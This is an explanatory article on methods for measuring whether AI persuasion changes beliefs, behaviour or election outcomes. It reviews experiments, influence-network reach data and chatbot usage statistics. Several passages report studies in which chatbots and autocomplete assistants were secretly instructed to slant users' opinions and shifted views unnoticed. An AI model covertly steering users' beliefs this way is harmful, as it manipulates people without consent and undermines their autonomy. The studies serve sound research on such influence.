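# Measuring whether AI-driven persuasion changes beliefs, behaviour or outcomes

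## The steps between a message and its effect

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do. The tool is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and converse, which people use through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The term also covers AI-written social media posts and shopping assistants that recommend products. Researchers have run experiments on persuasion by leaflets, canvassers and advertisements since the 1920s, and most of their methods also apply to AI. With AI, as with earlier forms of persuasion, a message has to pass several steps before it changes a vote or a purchase, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

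In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid people to discuss immigration with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They had told it to argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Right after the conversation, support for that policy was about 13 percentage points higher than in a comparison group, and about a month later the gap was still 5 points.

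Outside paid studies, people seldom talk to chatbots about elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when midterm elections were approaching. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% concerned politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into everyday use for eight weeks, opinion on a universal basic income moved by about 1 point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

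### Receiving and accepting

The psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, from exposure and attention to behaviour and its reinforcement (listed by The Communication Initiative). Part of the audience drops out at every step. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, on an American campaign to get children exercising, therefore concludes that a campaign needs very high exposure to have a measurable effect across a population.

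McGuire also grouped the steps into reception, which covers attention and comprehension, and yielding to the message received, as Chaiken (1980) recounts. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller used a similar pair, "receive" and "accept", in a theory of public opinion. In this theory, receiving a message means both encountering and understanding it. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) traces the two-step idea to McGuire's work of 1968. According to the summary in *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it, but people resist a message only if they know enough to see that it conflicts with their politics. The people who are easiest to reach may well, therefore, be the hardest to persuade.

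Chen and colleagues applied the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to chatbots. They objected that nearly all earlier work had measured acceptance among people whom the researchers had made sure would receive the message.

### Where a message can stop

Receiving and accepting are still fairly broad steps. *Reach* is the number of people or accounts a message got to or could have got to. *Exposure* is a particular person's actual encounter with the message, which researchers ideally measure from logs. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook, that offered a dollar to anyone who would talk with their chatbot. The advertisements appeared to 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one per hundred users.

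*Comprehension* means that an exposed person understood the message, and *recall* means that the person can later report having encountered it or what it said. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, a study of a Western Australian campaign that promoted the arts as good for mental health, surveyed 661 people. About 24% remembered the message, with or without a prompt. Of those, only 49% had understood it.

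People can also remember a message without changing their opinion. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968), 55 people read the same twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against. Some had to learn only the favourable arguments, some only the unfavourable ones, and some all twelve. People who studied one side remembered on average 3.0 of the arguments they had studied and 0.3 of the others. Yet opinions did not differ between the groups, either immediately afterwards or a week later. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in opinion, but the very large difference in recall clearly did not produce a large difference in opinion.

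A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, while an *attitude* is how far the person favours or opposes something. Someone might believe a chatbot's claim that a senator voted for a hospital bill and still dislike the senator as much as before. *Behaviour* is an observed action, such as a signature, donation, purchase or recorded vote, not a stated intention. Zaller describes research by Gabriel Lenz in which party leaders persuaded their supporters to adopt new opinions on major issues, but the supporters then gave those opinions little weight when choosing candidates.

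Finally, behaviour can change without changing a *collective outcome*, a result above the level of the individual, such as who wins an election or which policy passes. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field studies, reports an experiment on 29,380 voters in New Haven before the 1998 congressional election. Visits from canvassers raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. The additional votes could have changed the winner only if they had favoured one side by more than the margin.

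*Awareness*, meaning noticing that someone is trying to persuade you, has no fixed place in this order, since people can change their minds with or without it. The order is also less strict than a list makes it look. For example, a person may forget a conversation but keep the opinion they formed from it. Campaigns commonly rely on a sequence like this, but Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) note in *From awareness to behaviour* that researchers have rarely tested it.

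### What an experiment adds

Counting how many people pass each step does not measure the message's effect. In the Australian survey, 97% of the people who remembered and understood the message agreed with it, and 72% of those who agreed intended to act on it. Multiplying the percentages for all four steps gives about 8% of respondents who passed every step. But 89% of all respondents agreed with the message, although most of them did not remember it, and 42% of all respondents intended to act. Much of the agreement would presumably have existed without the campaign.

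Researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without the message. Nobody can observe that, so they use a *randomised experiment*, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Chen and colleagues randomly divided 5,198 people into groups. Some chatted with Claude, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and the *control group* watched a video unrelated to immigration. Because chance formed the groups, they were alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits the researchers didn't measure. A later difference in opinion that is too large to be luck must then come from the treatment. Velez and colleagues gave their comparison group a chat about autumn. This is an *active control*, a similar interaction on an unrelated topic, and it rules out the possibility that merely chatting with a machine shifts the answers.

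Three units turn up constantly in the results:

- A *percentage point* is the plain difference between two percentages. A rise in support from 50% to 52% is 2 percentage points, though it is also a 4% increase in the number of supporters.
- A *standard deviation* measures how widely answers spread around their average. When answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the middle. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.
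- A *95% confidence interval* is a range that allows for the luck of the draw. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues also report an effect of 0.36 for their chatbot, but in scale points, so it was a smaller shift. The open conversation's 21-point effect has an interval of 16.9 to 24.9. The 1-point effect of the eight weeks has an interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so on that question the data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect of more than 3 points.

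### Three ways to state one effect

The *assignment effect*, also called the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between people randomly assigned to a treatment and people not assigned to it, whether or not the treatment reached them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an advertising trial on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users in which only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements saw any. The assignment effect includes the other 36%. Leaving them out would be a mistake because people who visit the pages that carry the advertisements may differ from people who do not, including in how they shop. This problem is called *self-selection* because people's own choices determine who is exposed, so the exposed and the unexposed differ from the start.

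There is a legitimate way to get at the effect of exposure itself. Imagine sorting everyone in an experiment by what they would do under either assignment. Some people would meet the message in any case, some never would, and some would meet it only if chance assigned them to it. Assignment makes no difference to the exposure of people who would always or never meet the message, so it should make no difference to their opinions. The whole assignment effect then comes from the people who meet the message because of their assignment. Their share of the population is simply the difference in exposure between the two groups, so

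$$\text{effect among the reached} = \frac{\text{assignment effect}}{\text{difference in exposure}}$$

The technical name for this quantity is the complier average causal effect, or local average treatment effect.

The division rests on two assumptions. The first is that assignment affects people only through exposure. This would fail if a chatbot instructed to promote a policy also became more irritating on every other subject, and the irritation turned people against the policy. The formula would wrongly attribute that effect to the conversations about the policy. The second assumption is that assignment makes nobody less likely to be exposed. A clumsy invitation could violate it by putting off people who would otherwise have raised the topic themselves. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to the people who were reached. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the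 Local Average Treatment Effect* points out that the treatment might have worked best on the people who stayed away.

In the eight-week experiment, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points. Dividing the assignment effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of just under 0.07 among the people reached. That is still far below 0.36, so limited exposure cannot be the only reason the stealthy chatbot had so little effect.

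DellaVigna and Gentzkow go one division further. Someone who already agrees cannot be won over, so their *persuasion rate* also divides by the share of people not already convinced:

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message asks, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares exposed to it, and $y_0$ is the share that would have done it with no message. When $y_0$ is unknown, researchers usually use $y_C$ instead.

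Suppose a study assigns 1,000 people to a chatbot that argues for a policy and 1,000 to a control group. In the control group, nobody sees the argument and 500 people support the policy. In the chatbot group, 400 people see the argument and 520 support the policy. The 20 extra supporters are 2% of the 1,000 people assigned to the chatbot, so the assignment effect is 2 percentage points. They are 5% of the 400 people who saw the argument, so the effect among people reached is 5 points. If half of those 400 would have supported the policy anyway, only 200 were left to convince, so the persuasion rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

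All three figures come from the same 20 people, and which one to use depends on the question. A campaign deciding whether to pay for the same programme again should use the 2 points, which take into account the programme's failures to reach people. The 5 points are a better guide to what would happen if more people of the same kind had the conversation. The 10% measures how convincing the argument is to people who do not yet agree. Comparing a persuasion rate from one study with an assignment effect from another can mislead. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing that raises turnout by only 1 point has a persuasion rate of 50%, because it reaches just a tenth of voters and 80% of the population would vote anyway.

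Dividing also adds no evidence, because the margin of error grows with the estimate. If the 2-point estimate had a margin of error of 2 points, the 5-point estimate would have a margin of about 5 points, and the 10% estimate a margin of about 10 points.

The persuasion rate is also the easiest of the three to get wrong. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that calculating it requires the share of people reached who already agreed, which may be very different from the share in the whole control group. If 80% of the 400 exposed people had already agreed, only 80 would have been left to convince, and the true rate would be 25%. If 20% had already agreed, it would be about 6%. The usual shortcut, which uses the control group's share, gives 10% in both cases. It also assumes that the message drives nobody away, but winning 30 people and losing 10 would produce the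 same net gain of 20.

With real data, the shortcut can give impossible results. Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment that gave some people a free subscription to the *Washington Post*. Support for the Democratic candidate for governor was about 5 points higher among them, but regular newspaper reading had risen only from 50% to 56%, and dividing by that small difference gave a persuasion rate of 110%. Using the correct share of people who were already convinced lowered the estimate to 81%, and even the 80% confidence interval ran from 12% to 100%.

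In a less extreme case, canvassers in New Haven raised turnout by 2.4 points and spoke to about 28% of the households assigned to them, which implies an increase of 8.6 points among those they reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6%, assuming that the households found at home were as likely to vote as the rest. Without that assumption, Jun and Lee calculate only that the rate among those reached was at least 8.6%.

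## Reach and exposure

Researchers calculate both the effect among people reached and the persuasion rate by dividing by the share of people exposed, so an error in measuring exposure causes an error in both estimates. Exposure is hard to measure because platforms record posts, views, accounts and conversations, which don't show whether a person took in a message. Outside researchers can also seldom see these records.

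### Posts, views, accounts and people

In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks of coordinated accounts that Meta had caught targeting Americans around the election while hiding who ran them. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which gave the team unusually good access. The networks operated before chatbots were in general use, but anyone counting the audience for AI-written posts faces the same problems.

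The number of posts is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. The 49 networks ran 4,714 accounts on Facebook and Instagram and published almost 100,000 posts, yet eight of the networks each reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook. A post count measures the poster's effort, and posting takes very little effort with a language model.

Views are closer to exposure, but they can count the same person many times. On Facebook, 36.8 million users viewed the networks' content 175 million times. On Instagram, 3.0 million users viewed it 70 million times. Instagram therefore had 40% as many views as Facebook but 8% as many viewers.

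The two platforms also define a view differently, and neither definition requires that anyone read the post. According to the supplement by Appel and colleagues, Facebook counts a view when a post is on screen for more than 250 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to read a word. Instagram counts one when a single pixel appears for any length of time, and it counts a post with several pictures once for the post and once more for each picture seen. These rules may explain some of the difference between 23 views per user on Instagram and 5 on Facebook.

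A second problem, which averages hide, is that a few heavy users account for most of the views. The most exposed 1% of Facebook's active American users, about 2.5 million people, accounted for 55% of all views of network content, or about 38 views each over eight months. The other 34 million people who saw anything from the networks had just over 2 views each, so the overall average of 4.8 represents neither group well. On Instagram, the top 1% accounted for 96% of the views. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of research on false and inflammatory content online. Most people see little of it, while exposure is high among a narrow fringe strongly motivated to look for it.

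Counting accounts can also overstate how many people were reached. Appel and colleagues assumed that each account belonged to one person, though they acknowledged that some people have several. The networks reached about 15% of Facebook's active adult accounts in the United States, and that number of accounts equalled about 15% of the voting-age population, so there were roughly as many active adult accounts as voting-age adults. Since many adults do not use Facebook, a fair number of the accounts must have been duplicates or fakes, or have belonged to people outside the voting-age population. Automated accounts can also inflate the audience. Appel and colleagues excluded the networks' own accounts, but only those that Meta had identified.

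### How 49 networks reached 37 million users

To compute reach, Appel and colleagues started from Meta's list of networks. Thirteen had political aims, and 36 sought money and posted about politics at least sometimes, usually to lure people to websites that earned money from clicks. The researchers then counted every adult American account that was active on at least one day between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021 and viewed at least one post from a network, either directly or through a reshare. With the half a million users who saw only the networks' advertisements, the total on Facebook was 37.3 million.

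Appel and colleagues call the 37 million figure a likely lower bound. Meta may have missed some networks and had not kept all the data on others, and the count leaves out comments, which some networks used heavily. However, duplicate accounts and quarter-second views inflate the figure. It seems safe to say that tens of millions of accounts were shown the networks' posts, but this doesn't mean 37 million people read one.

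Three networks reached nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of this content. The largest was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that worked for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA and used fake profiles posing as ordinary citizens. The other two seem to have used politics to make money. One was a group in Kosovo that had taken over a comedy page and posted memes and links to copies of Fox News articles.

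These three reached so many people because others reshared their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, while reshares by accounts outside the network reached 13 million. Only about 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw network content, or some 2 million, reshared it. Appel and colleagues describe these resharers as probably unwitting. But "outside the network" means only that Meta had not linked the account to it, and Meta gave the academics little explanation of how it decided. Some of the apparently ordinary resharers could have been fake accounts that Meta missed.

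Even among study participants who encountered this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up on average only 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. For the 1% with the highest share, it made up 3% or more.

### From exposure to effects

Appel and colleagues compared people who had seen the posts with people who had not, among about 73,000 Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to answer surveys and share their data. Only two networks, the one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia, had reached enough of these users to analyse. People who had seen the posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news, which at first made the posts look harmful.

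The researchers then reweighted the unexposed participants to match the exposed ones on characteristics measured beforehand, such as age, ideology, trust in the media and earlier news habits. Most of the differences disappeared. Two of the twelve adjusted estimates were still statistically distinguishable from zero, and one of those was in an unexpected direction, since people who engaged with the North Macedonian network's posts had slightly more faith in the election's legitimacy.

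This is an example of self-selection. Republicans over 45 who approved of Donald Trump and distrusted the media were more likely to click on the North Macedonian posts, and they were also more likely to doubt the election result regardless of the posts. Appel and colleagues could adjust for those traits because they had measured them. They warn that unmeasured traits could easily produce or hide a difference of this size, and that their results are not evidence for or against an effect of the networks.

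An experiment avoids the problem by changing exposure at random. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the same collaboration with Meta. It looked at pages, groups, websites and public accounts that repeatedly published misinformation. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Exposure was again very uneven, with 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of the content from these sources.

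For three months around the election, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut exposure in the feed by about 70%. They compared the two halves on ten outcomes for each platform, including media trust, political polarisation and how well people could separate true claims from false ones. They found no measurable effect on any of them, even among people who had been heavily exposed beforehand, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

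Because chance decided whose feed changed, the null result is much stronger evidence than the reweighted comparison of Appel and colleagues. It answers a narrower question than "does misinformation change minds?", however. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the misinformation researcher who wrote the UTS article, lists several reasons:

- A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Whatever they missed stayed in everyone's feed.
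- Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures against falsehoods around that election. One reanalysis of a companion study estimates that they had already cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%, so the control group was not seeing normal Facebook.
- The intervention removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.
- The participants were volunteers, who may differ from other users.

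Three posts a day for three months is about 270 posts, far more than the two or three views that most of Rally Forge's audience probably had from all the networks together. So the experiment is evidence against large, quick effects from exposure on that scale. But removing posts for three months would not necessarily undo beliefs formed over the preceding years, so a null result for removal does not rule out some effect from long exposure.

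### Asking people what they saw

Researchers without access to a platform's logs usually have to ask people what they saw, and the answers are often badly wrong. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), the political scientist Markus Prior compared Americans' survey answers about watching the television networks' evening news with audience estimates from Nielsen, which measures viewing with meters. The surveys exaggerated the audience by a factor of three on average, and by as much as eight in some demographic groups.

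Self-reports of digital media use are not much more accurate. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 comparisons of people's reported use with logs. The correlation was about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Threefold overreporting of exposure can make a message's effect look much smaller than it is. Suppose that 10% of people saw a message, which raised support among them by 6 percentage points, and that 30% say they saw it, including everyone who did. Two-thirds of the people who say they saw the message did not. If those people are otherwise like everyone else, support among the 30% will be only 2 points higher than among the rest, and a researcher who relies on the survey will report a third of the true effect.

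People who overstate their exposure may well differ from everyone else. Those who follow politics closely might overstate it more than others do and also hold firmer opinions. A survey could then show a link between exposure and opinion even if the message had no effect. Prior raised this possibility about research on media effects in general.

Asking people whether they have been exposed to covert persuasion is close to useless. Someone who took a Rally Forge profile for a real neighbour cannot report having seen a post from a fake account, and someone who didn't notice a chatbot slipping arguments into its answers cannot report that either. Surveys can give a rough idea of how many people use chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used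 chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information that way. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Prior's for political conversations with chatbots.

### Judging spread from outside

Investigators who uncover an influence operation often have neither logs nor a survey and can see only what is public. Ben Nimmo, one of Appel and colleagues' co-authors, designed the Breakout Scale for this situation in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It sorts operations into six categories by how far they have spread:

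1. The operation stays on one platform and within one community there.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or it appears on several platforms without leaving one community.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the platforms repeat its claims uncritically.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

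The scale is useful because anyone can apply it to public evidence while an operation is still running. It records which boundaries a message has crossed, but not how many people saw it, how often they saw it or whether they believed it. An operation in category 2 could have a bigger audience than one in category 4 whose claims appeared in a small newspaper. Reaching category 6 doesn't show that an operation changed beliefs or behaviour, since a government may respond because it fears such an effect, and a call for violence qualifies even if nobody acts on it.

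OpenAI has used the scale to rate covert operations that it caught using its models. In May 2024 it described five and rated none above category 2. In its 2026 threat reports, posts from the same AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views or almost none, apparently depending on which account had posted them. This fits what happened in 2020, when the group in Kosovo got its audience partly by taking over a page that already had followers, and Rally Forge got most of its audience from other people's reshares. Language models have made it much cheaper to write posts, but an operation still needs an account that people follow or strangers who will share its posts. Its reach also depends on how the platform ranks posts.

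### Conversations with chatbots

For a chatbot, exposure means a conversation in which the topic comes up, rather than a message seen briefly in a feed. Usually the user has to raise the topic. The company that runs the chatbot holds the conversation logs.

The September figures that Velez and colleagues cite come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 American conversations on the company's consumer app, Claude.ai. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that the sample was random. The 0.51% of conversations about elections or voting amounts to about 1,275. For a random sample of this size, the margin of sampling error on that percentage is about 0.03 percentage points either way.

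About 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That would be about 25 conversations in the sample, but EconoTimes reports that 0.01% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If so, there were fewer. People more often asked for information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a request for voting advice from Taylor, a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Taylor asked Claude for strategic voting options, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

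These shares depend heavily on what counts as political. Anthropic's broadest category, which covers 5.75% of conversations, includes help with government services. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used another Anthropic dataset and sorted conversations into 189 topics, puts politics at about half a percent, close to the share for home furnishing. It also found that only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

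The date of measurement matters at least as much. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in late September. Using the September figure to estimate how many voters consulted Claude just before voting would give a number that is far too low. Comparisons with earlier elections are also difficult. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that the election-related share of activity on Anthropic's products rose from under 0.5% to just over 1% shortly before the 2024 vote, but that figure included use through other companies' software, which an analysis of Claude.ai leaves out.

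Small shares can still mean many people. In every 100 million conversations, 0.51% is 510,000 conversations about elections, and 0.01% is 10,000 requests for voting advice. The share of *users* who talk about elections can also be much larger than the share of conversations. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a week and each conversation has the same 0.51% chance of being about elections. The share of users who have at least one such conversation is then

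$$1 - (1 - 0.0051)^{20} \approx 0.097$$

or nearly 10%. If the people who discuss elections instead have five such conversations each, the share falls to about 2%. Both cases produce exactly the same 0.51% of conversations, so a researcher who wants to know how many people a chatbot could have influenced needs logs that link conversations to users.

Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in prominent ones. Use in a particular judicial race could therefore be much heavier than the national average of one request in 10,000 conversations. Voters in low-profile contests often know little about the options, and relatively few votes can decide a close contest.

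## Comprehension, awareness and recall

A log can show that a chatbot's argument appeared on someone's screen, but not whether the person paid attention to it, understood it, noticed that it was meant to persuade, or remembered it later. Studies often substitute one measure for another, for instance by assuming that an advertisement had no effect on people who can't remember it.

### Attention

Researchers usually measure attention by time, such as how long a text stayed on screen. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI writing assistant that suggests the next words as a person types. The researchers analysed logs from 1,291 people who wrote short essays with or without the assistant. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused and vanished when typing resumed, staying on screen for about 110 seconds per essay. People also pause when they write alone,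 so not all of that was reading time. The researchers calculated that the same rule would have put suggestions on screen for 72 seconds in the essays written without AI. From the difference, they estimate that people spent at least 40 seconds or so weighing up suggestions.

Researchers can misjudge individual writers even with good logs. Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 other writers while replaying each one's session. Two had come to trust the assistant after a few sentences and begun accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Others read suggestions closely, disagreed, and wrote counterarguments. A researcher who only counted accepted suggestions would wrongly conclude that the first two writers were attentive and the others were unaffected.

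Many surveys include an attention check, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. This catches people who click through at random, but someone can read the survey carefully and still skim the message.

### Learning about politics from a chatbot

The standard measure of comprehension is a factual quiz, ideally given both before and after the message, because people already know some of the answers and guess others. A question such as "What did the chatbot say the policy would cost?" tests whether a person understood the message, while "What will the policy cost?" also tests whether the person believed it.

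Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used a measure of the second kind. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person was then randomly assigned a chatbot or a search engine, used it to research two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

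Doing research made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The effect was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, or roughly 30% higher odds of stronger agreement with true statements relative to false ones. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gains from chatbots and search as almost exactly the same. The estimates differ by only 0.02, but the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the data are consistent with an advantage for chatbots half as large as the average learning effect. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well past that in both directions. They found no clear difference, but they did not show that the two methods teach equally well.

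The chatbots taught people something but did not detectably persuade them more than a web search did. Their trust in politicians, experts and the media did not measurably change. Their policy views moved in a progressive direction by 0.23 on the model's scale, but by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told some chatbots to flatter the user's existing beliefs and others to argue for a randomly chosen side using only accurate information. Neither instruction measurably changed what people learned. The average change in opinion is weak evidence of whether the persuasive chatbots persuaded people, because some argued for the progressive side and some for the conservative side, so any shifts would tend to cancel out. The published analysis does not separate people by the side they heard.

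A quiz can also mismeasure knowledge if its answer key is wrong. One of the statements marked false was that some scientists had claimed lockdowns barely affected death rates. Some researchers did claim this, so a participant who found the claim and agreed with the statement would have counted as less well informed.

Feeling informed is not the same as knowing more, so *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of 397 political conversations with AI, measures changes in knowledge and confidence separately. Self-reported learning may partly reflect enthusiasm for the technology. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which tested a chatbot that gives voting advice, daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never used one.

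### Persuasion without awareness

To measure awareness, researchers usually ask people afterwards whether the material seemed biased or whether it influenced them. The question itself can plant the suspicion. People may also call something biased simply because they disagree with it, and someone can notice a slant without suspecting that anybody put it there on purpose. (A shopper who thinks an assistant favours one brand may not realise that the brand is paying.)

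*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that produced the essay logs described above. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

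In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full answer scale, this was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. The assistants affected the posts more, by about 0.5 standard deviations, partly because some people accepted suggestions for convenience. A researcher who judged opinions from the posts alone would have greatly overestimated how far people changed their minds.

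Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when it argued for the writer's own side, compared with 30% when it argued for the other side. Most people also did not think the assistant had changed their argument. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so it seems unlikely that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

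There are two reasons to be cautious about the 10% and 30% figures. First, "balanced and reasonable" combines two questions, so a person who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer. Second, Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask writers which side they had been on before it, because they worried that people who stated an opinion beforehand would stick to it. The answers differed between the groups by 0.14 standard deviations. Since people had been assigned to the groups at random, the writing task had probably changed how they remembered or reported their earlier opinions. Some of the people whom the assistant persuaded may therefore appear in the data as having agreed with it all along.

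Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, addressed this in two later experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing without help. The effect was also larger than in a group who read a list of the same arguments before writing, so the information in the suggestions cannot fully explain it.

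In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, so they did not have to rely on memory. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the views of those without one did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

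Warning people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling them straight afterwards. Awareness may offer little protection. But people given a general warning may still not recognise the bias in a particular suggestion, and the result doesn't show what would happen if they did.

Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest why the slant is hard to notice. Writers judged suggestions one at a time, mostly by whether they agreed with them. One had planned to write more about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Each suggestion can be reasonable even when the selection as a whole is one-sided. Because writers could reject any suggestion, they felt in full control, even though they did not control which ideas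 the assistant offered.

### What people remember

Researchers measure recall in two main ways. In free recall, people report what they remember without hints. In a recognition test, they look at the message and say whether they have seen it before. Free recall misses people who would know the message if they saw it, while recognition tests count some people who say yes only because the message seems familiar. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can include an invented message that nobody received. If 30% of people say they recognise the real message and 20% say they recognise the invented one, much of the apparent recognition is probably false.

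Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 adults just after the 2024 British election. When the survey listed chatbots among newspapers, television and other sources, 9% said they had used one to find out about politics in the past four weeks. When it asked chatbot users what they had used chatbots for over the same period, the share who had used them for this purpose worked out at 13% of all respondents.

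Even accurate recall is a poor guide to a message's effect, because people who care about a subject or already agree with the message tend to remember it better. Suppose half the population supports a policy and a message about it changes nobody's mind. If 40% of supporters remember the message but only 20% of opponents do, supporters will make up 67% of those who remember it and 43% of those who don't. A comparison of the two groups would make the message seem to have raised support by 24 points. Agreement with the Australian arts campaign was higher among people who remembered and understood its message than among respondents in general, perhaps because people who already valued the arts paid more attention to the advertisements.

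People can also forget a conversation that influenced them. A voter might learn from a chatbot in March that a bill would close the local hospital, and still oppose the bill in November with no memory of the conversation. A survey that relied on recall would count this voter as unexposed and understate the chatbot's effect.

### Dropping people who fail a check

Many researchers test comprehension after the message and drop everyone who fails, because they want to know how the message affects people who took it in. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why this can make an effect appear when there is none.

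Imagine a message that has no effect at all. Half the population is attentive and supports a policy at an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The other half is inattentive, with an average of 40. Chance divides people into a treatment group and a control group, so both groups average 50. The treatment group then takes a quiz on the message, which only the attentive people pass. If the researcher drops those who failed and compares the rest with the whole control group, the result is

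$$60 - \frac{60 + 40}{2} = 10$$

The researcher has compared attentive people with a mixture of attentive and inattentive people, which makes the message appear to have raised support by 10 points. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this false effect more precise.

Giving the control group a quiz on its own material does not reliably solve the problem. If that quiz is easier, so that all the attentive people and half the inattentive ones pass, the remaining control group averages 53.3, which leaves a false effect of 6.7 points. Even with equal pass rates, the comparison can be biased, because different kinds of people may fail each quiz.

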